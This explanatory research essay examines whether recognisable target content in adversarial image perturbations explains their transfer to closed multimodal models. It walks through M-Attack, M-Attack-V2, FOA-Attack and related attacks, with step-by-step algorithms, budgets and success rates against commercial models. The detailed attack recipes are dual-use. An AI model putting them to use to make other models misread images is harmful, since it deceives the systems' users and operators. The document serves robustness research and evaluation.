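# Semantic structure in image perturbations that transfer to commercial multimodal models

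## The question and the background it needs

An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an image that makes a model misread it. Researchers first described such changes in 2013, in image classifiers, which are networks that pick one label from a fixed list. More recently they have turned to multimodal models, which take pictures and text together and answer in sentences. Many of these models are closed, meaning that anyone can send them a picture and read the reply, but only the company that runs them can inspect the network. An attacker therefore computes the perturbation on openly available networks and tries it on the closed one, and this works surprisingly often. In the most successful attacks, amplifying the perturbation until it is visible reveals recognisable parts of the object that the closed model wrongly reports. The question is whether those parts make the attack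 work or merely accompany it.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such attack, M-Attack. The attacker alters one photograph, the source image, so that a model describes it as if it were a second photograph, the target image, while a person still sees the source. The attack worked on commercial models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a refined version still works on much newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The paper also tested it on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons about a picture before answering. For some images, o3's output mentioned suspicious visual artefacts, but its final answer still matched the target image.

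The explanations below use an example in which the source is a photograph of a harbour and the target is a photograph of an owl.

### From pixels to a sentence

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Open multimodal models usually process it in two stages. First, a neural network called an encoder turns the grid into a list of numbers called an embedding. Most current encoders are vision transformers, which cut the image into a fixed grid of squares, typically 14, 16 or 32 pixels to a side (the patch size). The encoder turns each square into a list of numbers, then updates each list using the others over many layers. A language model then writes a reply based on the encoder's output and the user's question. Companies do not publish the designs of closed models, so outsiders can only guess how closely those models follow this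 plan.

In this arrangement the language model never receives the pixels. If the encoder gives the altered harbour image roughly the embedding of an owl, the language model has to work from that embedding, and longer reasoning in words will not recover the harbour. Zhao and colleagues give this as their reason for testing o3. Its remarks about artefacts suggest that some trace of the tampering reaches the language model, but too little to change the answer.

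Similar images get embeddings that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b*,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. What counts as "similar" depends on how the encoder learned. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pictures paired with their captions: training pulled the embedding of each picture towards the embedding of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Its sense of similarity therefore leans towards whatever people bother to write about pictures. DINOv2, which Meta released in 2023, learned from images alone, by producing matching outputs for different views of the same picture. If it groups owls with owls, it does so because of regularities in the pictures, since no caption ever named one.

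### What a small change can hold

The attacker wants to push the harbour's embedding towards the owl's. Because an encoder is a smooth function of its input, the attacker can calculate, for every pixel value at once, how much the similarity to the owl would rise if that value went up by a tiny amount. This list of slopes is the gradient. Nudging each value in the direction its slope indicates, recalculating and repeating many times is the core of nearly every attack of this kind. Written out, with *x* for the source, *t* for the target, *f* for the encoder and *δ* for the perturbation, the attacker's problem is

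$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

The limit *ε* is the perturbation budget, usually 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. A change of that size, about 6 per cent of the full range in either direction, is easy to overlook in a busy photograph but can look like grain in a clear sky.

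Changes this small can have large effects because there are so many of them. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for encoders, has 150,528 values. To a first approximation, the similarity changes by the sum of each slope times its nudge, so the attacker gets the largest change the budget allows by moving every value the full 16 steps in its favourable direction. Each contribution is tiny, but they add up because they all have the same sign.

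The budget limits how much each pixel value can change but not the pattern of changes across pixels. An attacker could measure each value in the owl photograph as a distance from mid-grey and divide those distances by eight. No value would then be further than 16 from zero, so a faint copy of the entire owl would fit within the budget and could be added to the harbour image. A perturbation within the budget therefore doesn't have to look like noise, or like an owl. Multiplying a perturbation by eight stretches it over the visible range so that people can inspect it.

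### Transfer, and why the target matters

Outsiders cannot calculate the gradient of a closed model, so they use a surrogate, an open encoder that stands in for it. More often they use an ensemble, which means they attack several surrogates at once and average the gradients. Averaging favours changes that help on all the surrogates over changes that exploit the oddities of one. The standard ensemble of Zhao and colleagues has four CLIP encoders, one with a patch size of 14, one with 16 and two with 32. A perturbation transfers if it succeeds on a model that the attacker did not use to compute it.

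Perturbations often fail to transfer. Zhao and colleagues ran an older attack with a single CLIP encoder as its surrogate and the same budget of 16, and it succeeded on at most 3 per cent of images on each of three current commercial models. The argument over visible structure is about what distinguishes the perturbations that transfer from those that do not.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the answer the attacker chose. Untargeted transfer is weak evidence about what models have in common, because the perturbation may simply degrade the image. One model might label a harbour as a car park and another might label it as a quilt, and both would count as successes. General damage is a poor explanation when a closed model reports an owl and the attacker chose an owl beforehand, because the model could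 have given so many other answers. The perturbation must contain information about owls in a form that both the surrogates and the closed model can use. Targeted success alone does not show whether people can use that information too.

### Two readings of the same result

One explanation, the planted-content reading, is that the perturbation adds content to the image. The altered harbour photograph would then contain a faint owl, and any competent viewer sensitive enough to detect it would report one. Li and colleagues argue for something close to this. They examined perturbations that had failed against commercial models and found that these looked like draws from a uniform distribution, without clear semantic detail. They designed M-Attack to put explicit detail of the target into local regions, and its success rate passed 90 per cent on GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models of the time. The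 contrast makes a link between structure and success plausible. But M-Attack also searches differently from its predecessors, and comparing whole attacks cannot separate the effect of the search method from that of the structure.

The rival account, the shared-sensitivity reading, is that networks with similar training come to rely on similar patterns, many of which mean nothing to people. A perturbation that exploits these patterns in the surrogates therefore also affects the closed model. Earlier work on adversarial attacks favours this view. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) point out in *Ensemble everything everywhere* that attacks on classifiers transfer surprisingly well between models and architectures but have no comparable effect on human viewers. If those attacks worked by adding a recognisable owl to the image, people should be at least slightly susceptible. On this account, the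 visible owl in a modern perturbation could be a by-product. The pattern that triggers an encoder's response to owls may happen to include an owl-like outline, while the effect comes from the many other features in the pattern.

The two can also be true together, of different parts of one perturbation.

Much of the literature frames this dispute in terms of robust and non-robust features. A feature is any pattern in an image that helps predict its label. A robust feature keeps predicting the label after small adversarial changes to the image, as the overall shape of an owl presumably would. A non-robust feature predicts the label well on ordinary photographs, but small adversarial changes can make it predict the wrong label. An example would be a very faint texture pattern that is common in pictures of owls and rare elsewhere.

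The definitions of robust and non-robust features refer to a label and a budget, not to human perception, so robust features need not be humanlike and non-robust features can be meaningful. Suppose that a faint but recognisable owl is enough to flip an encoder's owl detector at a budget of 16. The feature that the detector measures is then non-robust at that budget, even though the perturbation looks like an owl. Recognisable structure in a successful perturbation therefore does not show that the attack used robust features.

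### Four claims inside the planted-content reading

The planted-content reading depends on four claims: the perturbations contain semantic structure, that structure causes the transfer, different models share the features it acts on, and those features are humanlike. Evidence for one claim is easy to mistake for evidence for another, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as evidence for each.

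The claim that a perturbation contains semantic structure is about the perturbation alone, so the natural test is to show people the amplified perturbation without the source, the target or the model's reply, and have them pick the target from a list of candidates. Accuracy well above chance over a random sample of perturbations would support the claim. Chance performance, or success confined to a few handpicked examples, would count against it. Withholding the other information matters because a viewer who already knows the answer is "owl" will find two round eyes in almost any texture. Traces of the harbour in the source image also complicate the test, since an attack may gain as much from suppressing the source's edges as from drawing new ones.

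Testing whether the structure causes the transfer requires changing the structure directly. One experiment would remove or scramble the recognisable parts while holding constant the size of the perturbation and its effect on the surrogates. Whether transfer then collapses or survives would show whether it depended on those parts. The reverse experiment would add structure by hand, such as the faint one-eighth owl described above, without any optimisation. If that owl appears in closed models' answers as readily as the computed one, planted content is sufficient for transfer. If it doesn't appear, the computed perturbation must contain something more than a visible owl.

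A mere correlation between clearer structure and higher success would be much weaker evidence, because both can have a common cause. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that M-Attack's gradients are almost unrelated from one step to the next, and they raised its success on GPT-6 Astra from 40 to 60 per cent mainly by averaging out that variation and steadying the target. A steadier search could well produce both cleaner outlines and better transfer, even if the closed model is responding to something other than the outlines.

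Pairs of models with the least in common give the best evidence of whether different models share the features. If a perturbation computed only on CLIP encoders moved DINOv2's embedding towards the owl, and one computed only on DINOv2 did the same to CLIP's, the shared feature would be unlikely to be peculiar to learning from captions. Transfer only within one family of encoders would suggest something narrower. Results on commercial models are harder to interpret because outsiders cannot check which encoders they contain. If a commercial model's encoder is descended from CLIP or was trained in nearly the same way, successful transfer mostly shows that similar encoders share features. Both readings predict that models share features and disagree only about what those features are, so evidence of sharing cannot decide between them.

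The claim that the features are humanlike is the most ambitious and the easiest to mistake for an established one. People's ability to recognise an owl in a perturbation amplified eight times does not show that they use the pattern at the strength the model received. Testing this would require showing people the altered photograph itself, perhaps briefly, and perhaps asking them to choose between "owl" and an equally wrong alternative. The claim would gain support if they favoured "owl" more often than they did with a control perturbation of the same size, and further support if alterations that weaken the effect on models also weakened it on people. Evidence against the claim would include a perturbation that strongly affects models but leaves people's choices at chance, or two perturbations that look equally owl-like to people but differ greatly in their effect on models.

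The answer could also fall between yes and no. A person who notices the faint owl will say that the picture shows a harbour with some odd marks in the water, while the model reports an owl. Both may have detected the same feature but given it very different weight. The model would then have humanlike features without humanlike judgement about them.

### What hangs on the answer

A network that classifies photographs as people do may have learned the concepts people use, or other patterns that usually give the same answers. Ordinary tests are poor at distinguishing these possibilities. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe two functions, one implicit in human vision and one that a network learns from pixels and labels. The two agree on training images, test images, noisy images and even fairly unusual inputs, but they are not identical. An attacker searches for inputs on which they disagree.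 Adversarial perturbations are therefore among the main evidence for the view that machine vision is fundamentally unlike human vision.

The planted-content reading would weaken that evidence considerably. A model that reports a faint owl because the image contains one has given it too much weight, and the error would be modest evidence that the model has something like the human concept of an owl. If the shared-sensitivity reading is right, separately built networks have instead converged on a common way of seeing that differs from the human one.

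The answer also bears on robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis is that a model whose adversarial attacks *typically* look interpretable to people will also be hard to attack. Perturbations with recognisable content easily defeat commercial models, but this doesn't necessarily refute the hypothesis, because those perturbations may not be typical of the attacks that work. M-Attack's designers built it to favour semantic detail, so the look of its perturbations may reflect the attack more than the model. A commercial model fooled by a faint owl may be fooled just as easily by patterns with no recognisable content.

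## How the perturbations are computed

How a perturbation looks depends on both the models under attack and how the attacker searched for it. The main attacks since 2023 have nearly the same objective and differ mostly in how they search.

### The objective and what it leaves open

As Li and colleagues set it out, the attacker starts from a desired description and picks a target image that fits it. The common objective is then the one given earlier for a single encoder, averaged over the surrogates $f_1, \dots, f_m$:

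$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, f_j(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel value } i.$$

This formula does not take the perturbation's appearance into account, and a vast number of perturbations satisfy it about equally well. CLIP ViT-B/32, a common surrogate, turns 150,528 pixel values into 512 numbers. For very small changes, at least 150,016 independent directions in pixel space therefore leave its embedding unchanged. With four encoders of that size, more than 148,000 such directions would remain. The objective does not depend on what the attacker adds in those directions, so the search procedure determines it. In a related criticism, Li and colleagues argue that optimising the formula aligns two images in embedding space but does not guarantee meaningful content in the image itself.

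### Whole image to whole image

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) introduced AttackVLM, the simplest attack in this line. They compared two ways of altering a photograph to match a target sentence. The first matched the photograph's embedding to the sentence's, which is possible because CLIP places images and text in one space. The second used an image generator such as Stable Diffusion to turn the sentence into a picture, then matched the whole altered photograph to the whole generated picture. Both used a budget of 8 and 100 small gradient steps.

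Text matching scored far higher than image matching on the surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/32. Unrelated photographs had an average similarity of 0.14 to the target sentence, and pictures generated from the sentence averaged 0.31. Image matching raised the altered photographs to 0.30, while text matching raised them to 0.57, almost twice the score of the generated pictures.

The advantage vanished on other models. Image matching produced replies closer to the target sentence on all six open multimodal models tested, though the difference was tiny on two of them. Zhao, Pang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A plausible explanation is that text matching pushed the embedding into a region that ordinary pictures never reach, where different encoders are less likely to agree. Image matching avoids this because its target is the embedding of a picture. Later attacks kept image matching but relied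 on transfer alone, dropping the AttackVLM stage that refined the perturbation by repeatedly querying the attacked model.

### Ensembles and flat optima

AttackVLM computes each perturbation on a single encoder, so the perturbation can depend on that encoder's quirks. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) had already analysed how to use several surrogates well. It treats the surrogates like training data and the unseen model like test data. A good perturbation should generalise from the surrogates to the unseen model, as a good classifier generalises from its training photographs to new ones.

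Suppose the search stops at an image $x$, and let $p_i$ be the nearest image that is optimal for attacking model $i$. The attack falls short on that model by an amount that depends on how far $x$ is from $p_i$ and how steeply the loss (the quantity the attacker wants to make small) rises around $p_i$. With $H_i$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which measures that steepness, Chen and colleagues bound the average shortfall, up to a factor of one half, by a product:

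$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\|H_i\|_F\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\|x-p_i\|_2^2\big].$$

The bound assumes that steepness and distance are uncorrelated across models. To keep the bound small, the attack looks for a point that is close to every model's optimum and where the loss is flat, so that a model whose optimum is slightly displaced still gives nearly the same result. Chen and colleagues call such a point a common weakness and their method the Common Weakness Attack (CWA).

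The method pursues the two properties separately. To find a flat region of the loss landscape, it first takes a step in the wrong direction and computes the improvement from there, which disfavours solutions that work only at one exact point. To get close to every surrogate's optimum, it updates the image in small steps on one surrogate after another, instead of averaging over the surrogates once, as a simple ensemble would. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure increases the cosine similarity between the surrogates' gradients, so the search moves towards changes that work across the surrogates.

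In *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2023) combined CWA with a method that alters the image's frequency spectrum before computing gradients, producing SSA-CWA. Their main attack on Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, had no target, so instead of using the common objective it maximised the distance between the embeddings of the altered and original images. They counted any wrong description of the main object as success. Later comparisons used the same search with a target image, which is why SSA-CWA appears alongside the other attacks here.

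Dong and colleagues also tried optimising a target sentence through entire open multimodal models, including the language model. This was less effective against Bard than attacking the encoders alone. They suggest that vision encoders are more similar across systems than language models are, which fits the later focus on embeddings.

Flatness and agreement are properties of the loss, and neither is defined in terms of outlines or objects. If SSA-CWA produces a recognisable shape, that is because shapes happen to be among the things its surrogates agree on.

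### A generator in place of a search

The attacks so far start afresh for every pair of images. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *AnyAttack*, instead trained a network to produce perturbations directly. This generator, $G$, receives the embedding of the target image and outputs a perturbation. Training adds the perturbation to a random, unrelated photograph $x_r$ and adjusts the generator so that the encoder's output for the sum matches its output for the target:

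$$\min_{G}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_r + G(f(t))),\; f(t)\big).$$

In the first stage of training, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ decreases with similarity to the right target and increases with similarity between mismatched pairs in the same batch. A perturbation that only suggested "animal" would do badly in a batch with several animals, so each perturbation has to carry more specific information. Zhang and colleagues also added each perturbation to several photographs at once, which discourages solutions that depend on the background. They trained the generator on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web images, with CLIP ViT-B/32 as the surrogate. They then fine-tuned it on smaller datasets, adding more encoders to improve transfer.

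The generator receives neither the source photograph nor the pixels of the target, so it can't fit the perturbation to the masts and quays of the harbour or make a faint copy of the owl photograph. Its only information about the owl is the 512 numbers of the embedding and whatever it learned in training about the patterns that produce such numbers. A recognisable owl in its output would therefore have to be a reconstruction from the embedding. This would mean that the encoder's summary of an owl can be turned back into pixels that show something a person can name.

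### M-Attack step by step

M-Attack returns to a separate search for each pair of images, and its change to that search is small. Where AttackVLM compares whole images at every step, M-Attack compares random parts. In the version that *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* presents as standard, the search starts from the unaltered harbour photograph and repeats these steps 300 times:

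1. Cut a random rectangle from the current altered photograph, covering between half and all of its area, and enlarge it to the full input size. Do the same to the owl photograph, or use the whole owl photograph; either works.
2. Feed both crops to each surrogate and compute the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.
3. Average the similarities over the surrogates. Li and colleagues used three CLIP models, with patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32.
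4. Calculate how each pixel value inside the harbour crop affects this average, and move the value by 1 in the direction that raises it. Pixels outside the crop stay as they are.
5. Pull back any value that has moved more than 16 from its original.

In symbols, with $T_s$ and $T_t$ for the random crops of source and target, one round is

$$g = \nabla_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(T_s(x+\delta)),\, f_j(T_t(t))\big), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\, -\varepsilon,\, \varepsilon\big),$$

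with step size $\alpha = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 16$. The sign function discards the size of each slope and keeps only its direction.

Cropping changes which perturbations score well. A search that compares the whole image every time can produce a pattern that spans the frame and works only when all its parts are present and in place. Under M-Attack, the next crop might cut that pattern in half, enlarge it and shift it against the encoder's grid of squares. To score well on most crops, the perturbation needs regions that each push the embedding towards the owl on their own.

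Li and colleagues want any two crops to overlap, which keeps the content consistent from step to step, and each to be able to include area that the other lacks, which adds variety. Two crops that each cover more than half the image always overlap. Comparing whole images instead of crops makes the overlap total and removes the variety.

### Why the centre gets the detail

In heat maps of the perturbations, Li and colleagues found that the changes gather towards the middle of the image as the steps accumulate. The geometry of the crops explains much of this. A square crop with half the area of the image has sides 71 per cent as long as the image's. Wherever it is placed, it includes the middle 41 per cent of the width and of the height, and larger crops include more. A central block with about 17 per cent of the image's area therefore receives an update at every step. A pixel near an edge receives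 one only when the crop reaches that far, and a pixel near a corner only when the crop reaches far enough both horizontally and vertically.

The central pixels also appear at many positions and sizes in the encoder's input. One crop places them at the upper left, and another places them at the lower right and slightly larger. Changes that help in all of these cases accumulate, while later steps soon undo changes that help in only one. Li and colleagues describe the result as shared content in the centre that gives way to more diverse details towards the margin.

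Part of this pattern would appear whatever the perturbation contained. More frequent updates alone would concentrate change in the centre, and photographers tend to centre their subjects, in both the source and target images. Concentrated change in the centre is therefore weak evidence that the change is meaningful.

Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for matching parts. If each part of the source can pair with the target part most similar to it, the total mismatch can be lower than the mismatch between two whole-image summaries. The proof is only a sketch and assumes that such similar parts exist. A lower mismatch also wouldn't explain transfer, because in their own comparison, matching whole images gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the worst transfer. AttackVLM's text matching failed in much the same way.

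### Matching local tokens as well

M-Attack compares a single embedding for each crop of the image. A vision transformer also outputs a final vector, called a token, for each square patch. A 224-by-224-pixel image with a patch size of 16 has 196 of these tokens. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FOA-Attack, which matches these local tokens as well as the embedding.

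Many of the tokens are redundant, since one patch of sky is much like the next. FOA-Attack therefore sorts the tokens of each image into three clusters and keeps only the cluster averages. If the attack fails, it tries again with five. For the owl photograph, the three might correspond roughly to plumage, branch and sky. The method then solves an optimal transport problem, which means finding the cheapest way to assign the clusters of the altered image to those of the target. The cost of pairing cluster $a$ with cluster $b$ is one minus their similarity, and $\pi_{ab}$ is the share of $a$ assigned to $b$:

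$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}} = \sum_{a,b} \pi_{ab}\,\big(1 - \langle X_a, Y_b\rangle\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \big(1-\cos(X,Y)\big) + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{local}}.$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the summaries of the altered image and the target, and $X_a$ and $Y_b$ are their cluster averages. The harbour's sky can pair with the owl's sky with little change, leaving the water and boats to move towards the plumage and branch. No term requires the plumage to end up where it was in the owl photograph.

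Jia and colleagues also replace the equal weighting of surrogates. At each step, they divide each surrogate's current loss by its previous loss. A ratio close to 1 means the attack is making slow progress on that surrogate, so they give it more weight. This keeps the attack from making easy progress on one surrogate and little on the rest.

Matching local tokens does not necessarily put local detail into the image, because the objective constrains the pixels only indirectly, through the tokens. The encoder updates each token using the others, so changes elsewhere in the image can shift the token for a patch of water towards "plumage".

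### Overlapping crops with unrelated gradients

M-Attack's gradients are almost unrelated from one step to the next, even though two successive crops usually share most of their pixels. Zhao, Li and colleagues found that the gradients have a cosine similarity near zero even on those shared pixels.

To find out why, they fixed the target and varied only the source crop. Similarity fell below 0.1 as soon as the overlap between two crops (their shared area divided by their combined area) dropped under 0.8. They trace this to the fixed grid of squares in vision transformers. Moving the crop by 8 pixels puts what was the border between two squares in the middle of one. Enlarging the crop adds to the effect, because a 32-pixel square covers 32 pixels of the photograph when the crop is the whole image but only about 23 when the crop is 160 pixels wide. Every token then has different contents, which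 changes the exchange of information between tokens and the gradient. The gradients also have large values in only a few places, so two similar patterns that are a few pixels apart can have almost no overlap. But the gradient pattern stayed consistent across heavily overlapping crops in ResNet-50, an older convolutional network that slides the same filters across the whole image.

The second cause is the cropping of the target. A new source crop changes which part of the harbour photograph is updated, whereas a new target crop changes the embedding that the image is optimized towards. If the target crop shows mostly branch, its embedding represents the owl poorly.

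M-Attack still often works, and a simplified calculation suggests how. In it, one pixel value near the centre moves by 1 at each of 300 steps and must stay within 16 of its original value. If its slope were equally likely to be positive or negative at each step, the pixel could finish almost anywhere in that range. If the slope were positive 55 per cent of the time, the pixel would finish above its original value more than nine times in ten. A weak preference that recurs can therefore have a strong effect on the perturbation, while everything else averages into something like uniform noise. Li and colleagues saw uniform-looking noise in the failed perturbations of earlier attacks, although they didn't trace it to this cause.

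### Averaging many crops

M-Attack-V2 does deliberately, within each step, what M-Attack achieves only over many. It draws $K$ source crops, ten by default, and averages their gradients before changing any pixel. Zhao, Li and colleagues write the gradient from crop $k$ as

$$g_k = \mu + \xi_k,$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all possible crops and $\xi_k$ is the deviation peculiar to this one. Let $\sigma^2$ be the expected squared length of a deviation, and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the deviations of two different crops. Expanding the square of the averaged deviation gives $K$ terms of size $\sigma^2$ and $K(K-1)$ cross terms of at most $\bar\rho\sigma^2$ each, all divided by $K^2$. Hence

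$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

Strictly, the limit on the cross terms also requires the correlations to be unrelated to the sizes of the deviations, a condition not stated in the published proof.

With ten crops and $\bar\rho = 0$, the second term vanishes and 10 per cent of the original variance remains. With $\bar\rho = 0.2$, the bound is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 per cent. Using a hundred crops would reduce the variance to 1 per cent in the first case, but would lower the bound only to 20.8 per cent in the second. No number of crops would bring the bound below 20 per cent when $\bar\rho = 0.2$.

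Zhao, Li and colleagues interpret the second term as what remains because the crops share a direction. That seems mistaken, because whatever the crops have in common on average is already in $\mu$, which is not part of the variance. They say the attack draws its crops independently, and the cross terms of independent deviations average to zero, so the 10 per cent figure is the relevant one. The 28 per cent case would apply if the choices of crops were linked, for instance if they all came from the same corner.

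The correlation $\bar\rho$ is also easy to confuse with the similarity between whole gradients, which rose from near zero in M-Attack to about 0.2 in M-Attack-V2. Averaging should produce roughly this rise. If the squared length of $\mu$ is one fortieth of $\sigma^2$, two single-crop gradients have a similarity of about 1/41, or 0.024, which is close to zero. Averaging ten independent crops cuts the variance tenfold and raises the similarity to 0.2. The agreement is only suggestive because M-Attack-V2 also steadies the target.

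The method crops the target only slightly and adds two auxiliary images from a photograph collection, chosen because their CLIP embeddings are close to the target's. For the owl photograph, these would probably be other owls. The search gives more weight to the original than to the auxiliaries, and including both favours what the pictures share over details of the individual bird and its branch. Zhao, Li and colleagues support this with an upper bound on how far the target embedding drifts. The bound is lower for mild crops of near neighbours than for drastic crops of one image, but this does not prove that the actual drift is smaller.

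M-Attack-V2 also uses momentum, which carries part of each gradient over into later steps. A gradient from ten steps ago still has about a third of the weight of the newest one. The method divides each value's update by its typical recent size to keep the spikes from dominating.

### What survives the averaging

Zhao, Li and colleagues define $\mu$ as whatever remains after averaging over crops, and the same reasoning applies to averaging over encoders. Anything common to the crops and encoders survives, whether or not a person could recognise it. They call $\mu$ the signal that injects the target and describe it as semantically consistent, but the mathematics doesn't establish that it is semantically consistent.

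Cropping filters out some unrecognisable patterns. A pattern that works only at one position on the grid, or only at one exact scale, will help on some crops and not on others. A faint owl face passes because it still looks like an owl face after a small shift or a modest enlargement. But a fine texture that encoders associate with feathers may pass just as easily, perhaps more easily. If the texture repeats across the image, every crop contains plenty of it, whereas a crop can cut through the only face.

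Averaging over encoders has a similar limit. The four standard surrogates of M-Attack-V2 are all CLIP models. If training on captions gave all four the same bias, averaging would preserve it, just as it preserves a meaningful shape such as the outline of an owl.

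## What commercial models report when shown the altered images

Researchers have to test whether a perturbation computed on CLIP encoders works on a closed model, and their only evidence is what the model writes. They therefore need a rule for deciding whether a reply describes the target. Most results since 2025 use two measures from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, and both rely on a language model for much of that decision.

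### Turning a reply into a score

The attack success rate is based on two separate descriptions by the attacked model, one of the altered image and one of the target image. Another language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.3 counts as a success. The judge's instructions assign 0.0 to 0.2 to unrelated subjects, 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share a general theme, and 0.5 to 0.7 to the same subject with details missing or a different perspective. Only scores of 0.7 or higher require the core meaning to match. If the target is an owl on a branch, a description of a parrot in a cage could therefore count as a success.

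To measure the keyword matching rate, people label each target image with up to four keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake" for a picture of a child eating cake. GPT-4o then looks for each keyword, or a word with a similar meaning, in the description of the altered image. The papers report the share of images whose description matches at least a quarter of the keywords (in practice, at least one), at least half, or all of them. The researchers checked a fifth of GPT-4o's matches by hand.

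A reply can match one keyword by luck, since words like "man" or "tree" fit many photographs. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of AttackVLM on GPT-6 Astra, the attack success rate was never above 2 per cent, yet 12 to 14 per cent of replies matched at least one keyword. Raising the perturbation budget from 4 to 16 barely changed that share, so most of these matches are probably coincidences. A keyword rate of 14 per cent at the lowest threshold is therefore close to zero in practice.

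Neither measure checks whether the model still describes the source image. A reply such as "a harbour with an owl superimposed on the water" contains the keyword "owl", and the judge's instructions call for a high score when one description merely adds information to the other. That reply is roughly what a sharp-eyed person might say, and reporting only an owl is a much bigger mistake, yet both could count as full successes.

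### M-Attack's results in 2025

The original tests used 100 pairs of images, a budget of 16 and the 0.3 threshold. M-Attack succeeded on 95 per cent of them with GPT-4o, 78 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.0 and 29 per cent with Anthropic's Claude 3.5. AnyAttack, the best of the earlier methods, reached 42, 48 and 23 per cent. SSA-CWA stayed below 10 per cent on all three models, and AttackVLM reached 2 per cent at most. M-Attack's results on two models that were new at the time were similar to those on their predecessors, at 95 per cent with GPT-4.5 and 37 per cent with Claude 3.7.

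The keyword results are weaker. On GPT-4o, 82 per cent of replies matched at least one keyword, 54 per cent matched half, and 13 per cent matched all. The share matching all keywords was 11 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 3 per cent on Claude 3.5. The judge counted 95 images as successes on GPT-4o, but only 82 replies contained any keyword, so it must have accepted at least 13 replies that contained none.

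The success rate also depended heavily on the budget. On GPT-4o it was 95 per cent at a budget of 16, 82 per cent at 8 and 26 per cent at 4. On Claude 3.5 it was 29, 5 and 1 per cent at the same budgets.

### How much of the target gets through

In a larger test on 1,000 images, M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 87 per cent at a threshold of 0.3 to 61 per cent at 0.5, 40 per cent at 0.7 and 6 per cent at 0.9. Going by the judge's instructions, the 61 per cent of replies that passed at 0.5 had the target's main subject, and the 40 per cent that passed at 0.7 had its core meaning. Another 26 per cent passed at 0.3 but failed at 0.5, so they shared little more than a theme with the target.

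The rates at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, as are those at 0.6 and 0.7. The judge evidently gave only a few distinct scores, probably the round numbers that mark the bands in its instructions. A rate can therefore stay the same across several thresholds and drop sharply at the next one. If many replies scored exactly 0.3, counting scores "above 0.3" rather than "at least 0.3" would change the headline figure considerably.

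The threshold also affects comparisons between attacks. On GPT-4o in this test, M-Attack was about twice as successful as AnyAttack at 0.3 but more than seven times as successful at 0.5, because AnyAttack's success rate fell from 42 to 8 per cent. Most of AnyAttack's apparent successes at 0.3 were replies on a related theme. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack was slightly ahead at 0.3, with 21 per cent against 19, which reverses the order found on 100 images.

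In the FOA-Attack paper, Jia and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5 because it requires the same subject. When they ran M-Attack on 1,000 images, 60 per cent met this threshold on GPT-4o, 45 per cent on Gemini 2.0 and 6 per cent on Claude 3.5, each within about a point of the original figures at that threshold. FOA-Attack raised these rates to 75, 53 and 12 per cent. In a test on 100 images, it also raised the share of GPT-4o replies with all keywords to 27 per cent.

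The models' descriptions usually include the target's subject or its general category, but only some of the action and setting. For the owl photograph, a typical success might be "a bird perched in a tree", whereas a full match would need the owl, the branch and the snow. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the planted-content reading, in which the model detects a faint but complete copy of the target. The results fit a perturbation that contains only parts of the target. They fit the shared-sensitivity reading equally well, because a pattern that means nothing to people could also push an embedding towards "bird" without specifying the branch.

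However, the low rate of full keyword matches probably exaggerates the loss, because even a short, accurate description of the target image might leave out one of its keywords. Scoring each model's description of the unaltered target the same way would show how high the rate could go.

### Newer models

The most recent models tested appear in the later version of Zhao and colleagues' M-Attack-V2 paper, which tests different models from the February 2026 version. The table gives success rates in per cent at a budget of 16 and a threshold of 0.3. The larger test did not include Claude Sonnet 5.5.

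| Model | M-Attack, 100 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 100 pairs | M-Attack, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 28 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 26 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 32 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | – | – |
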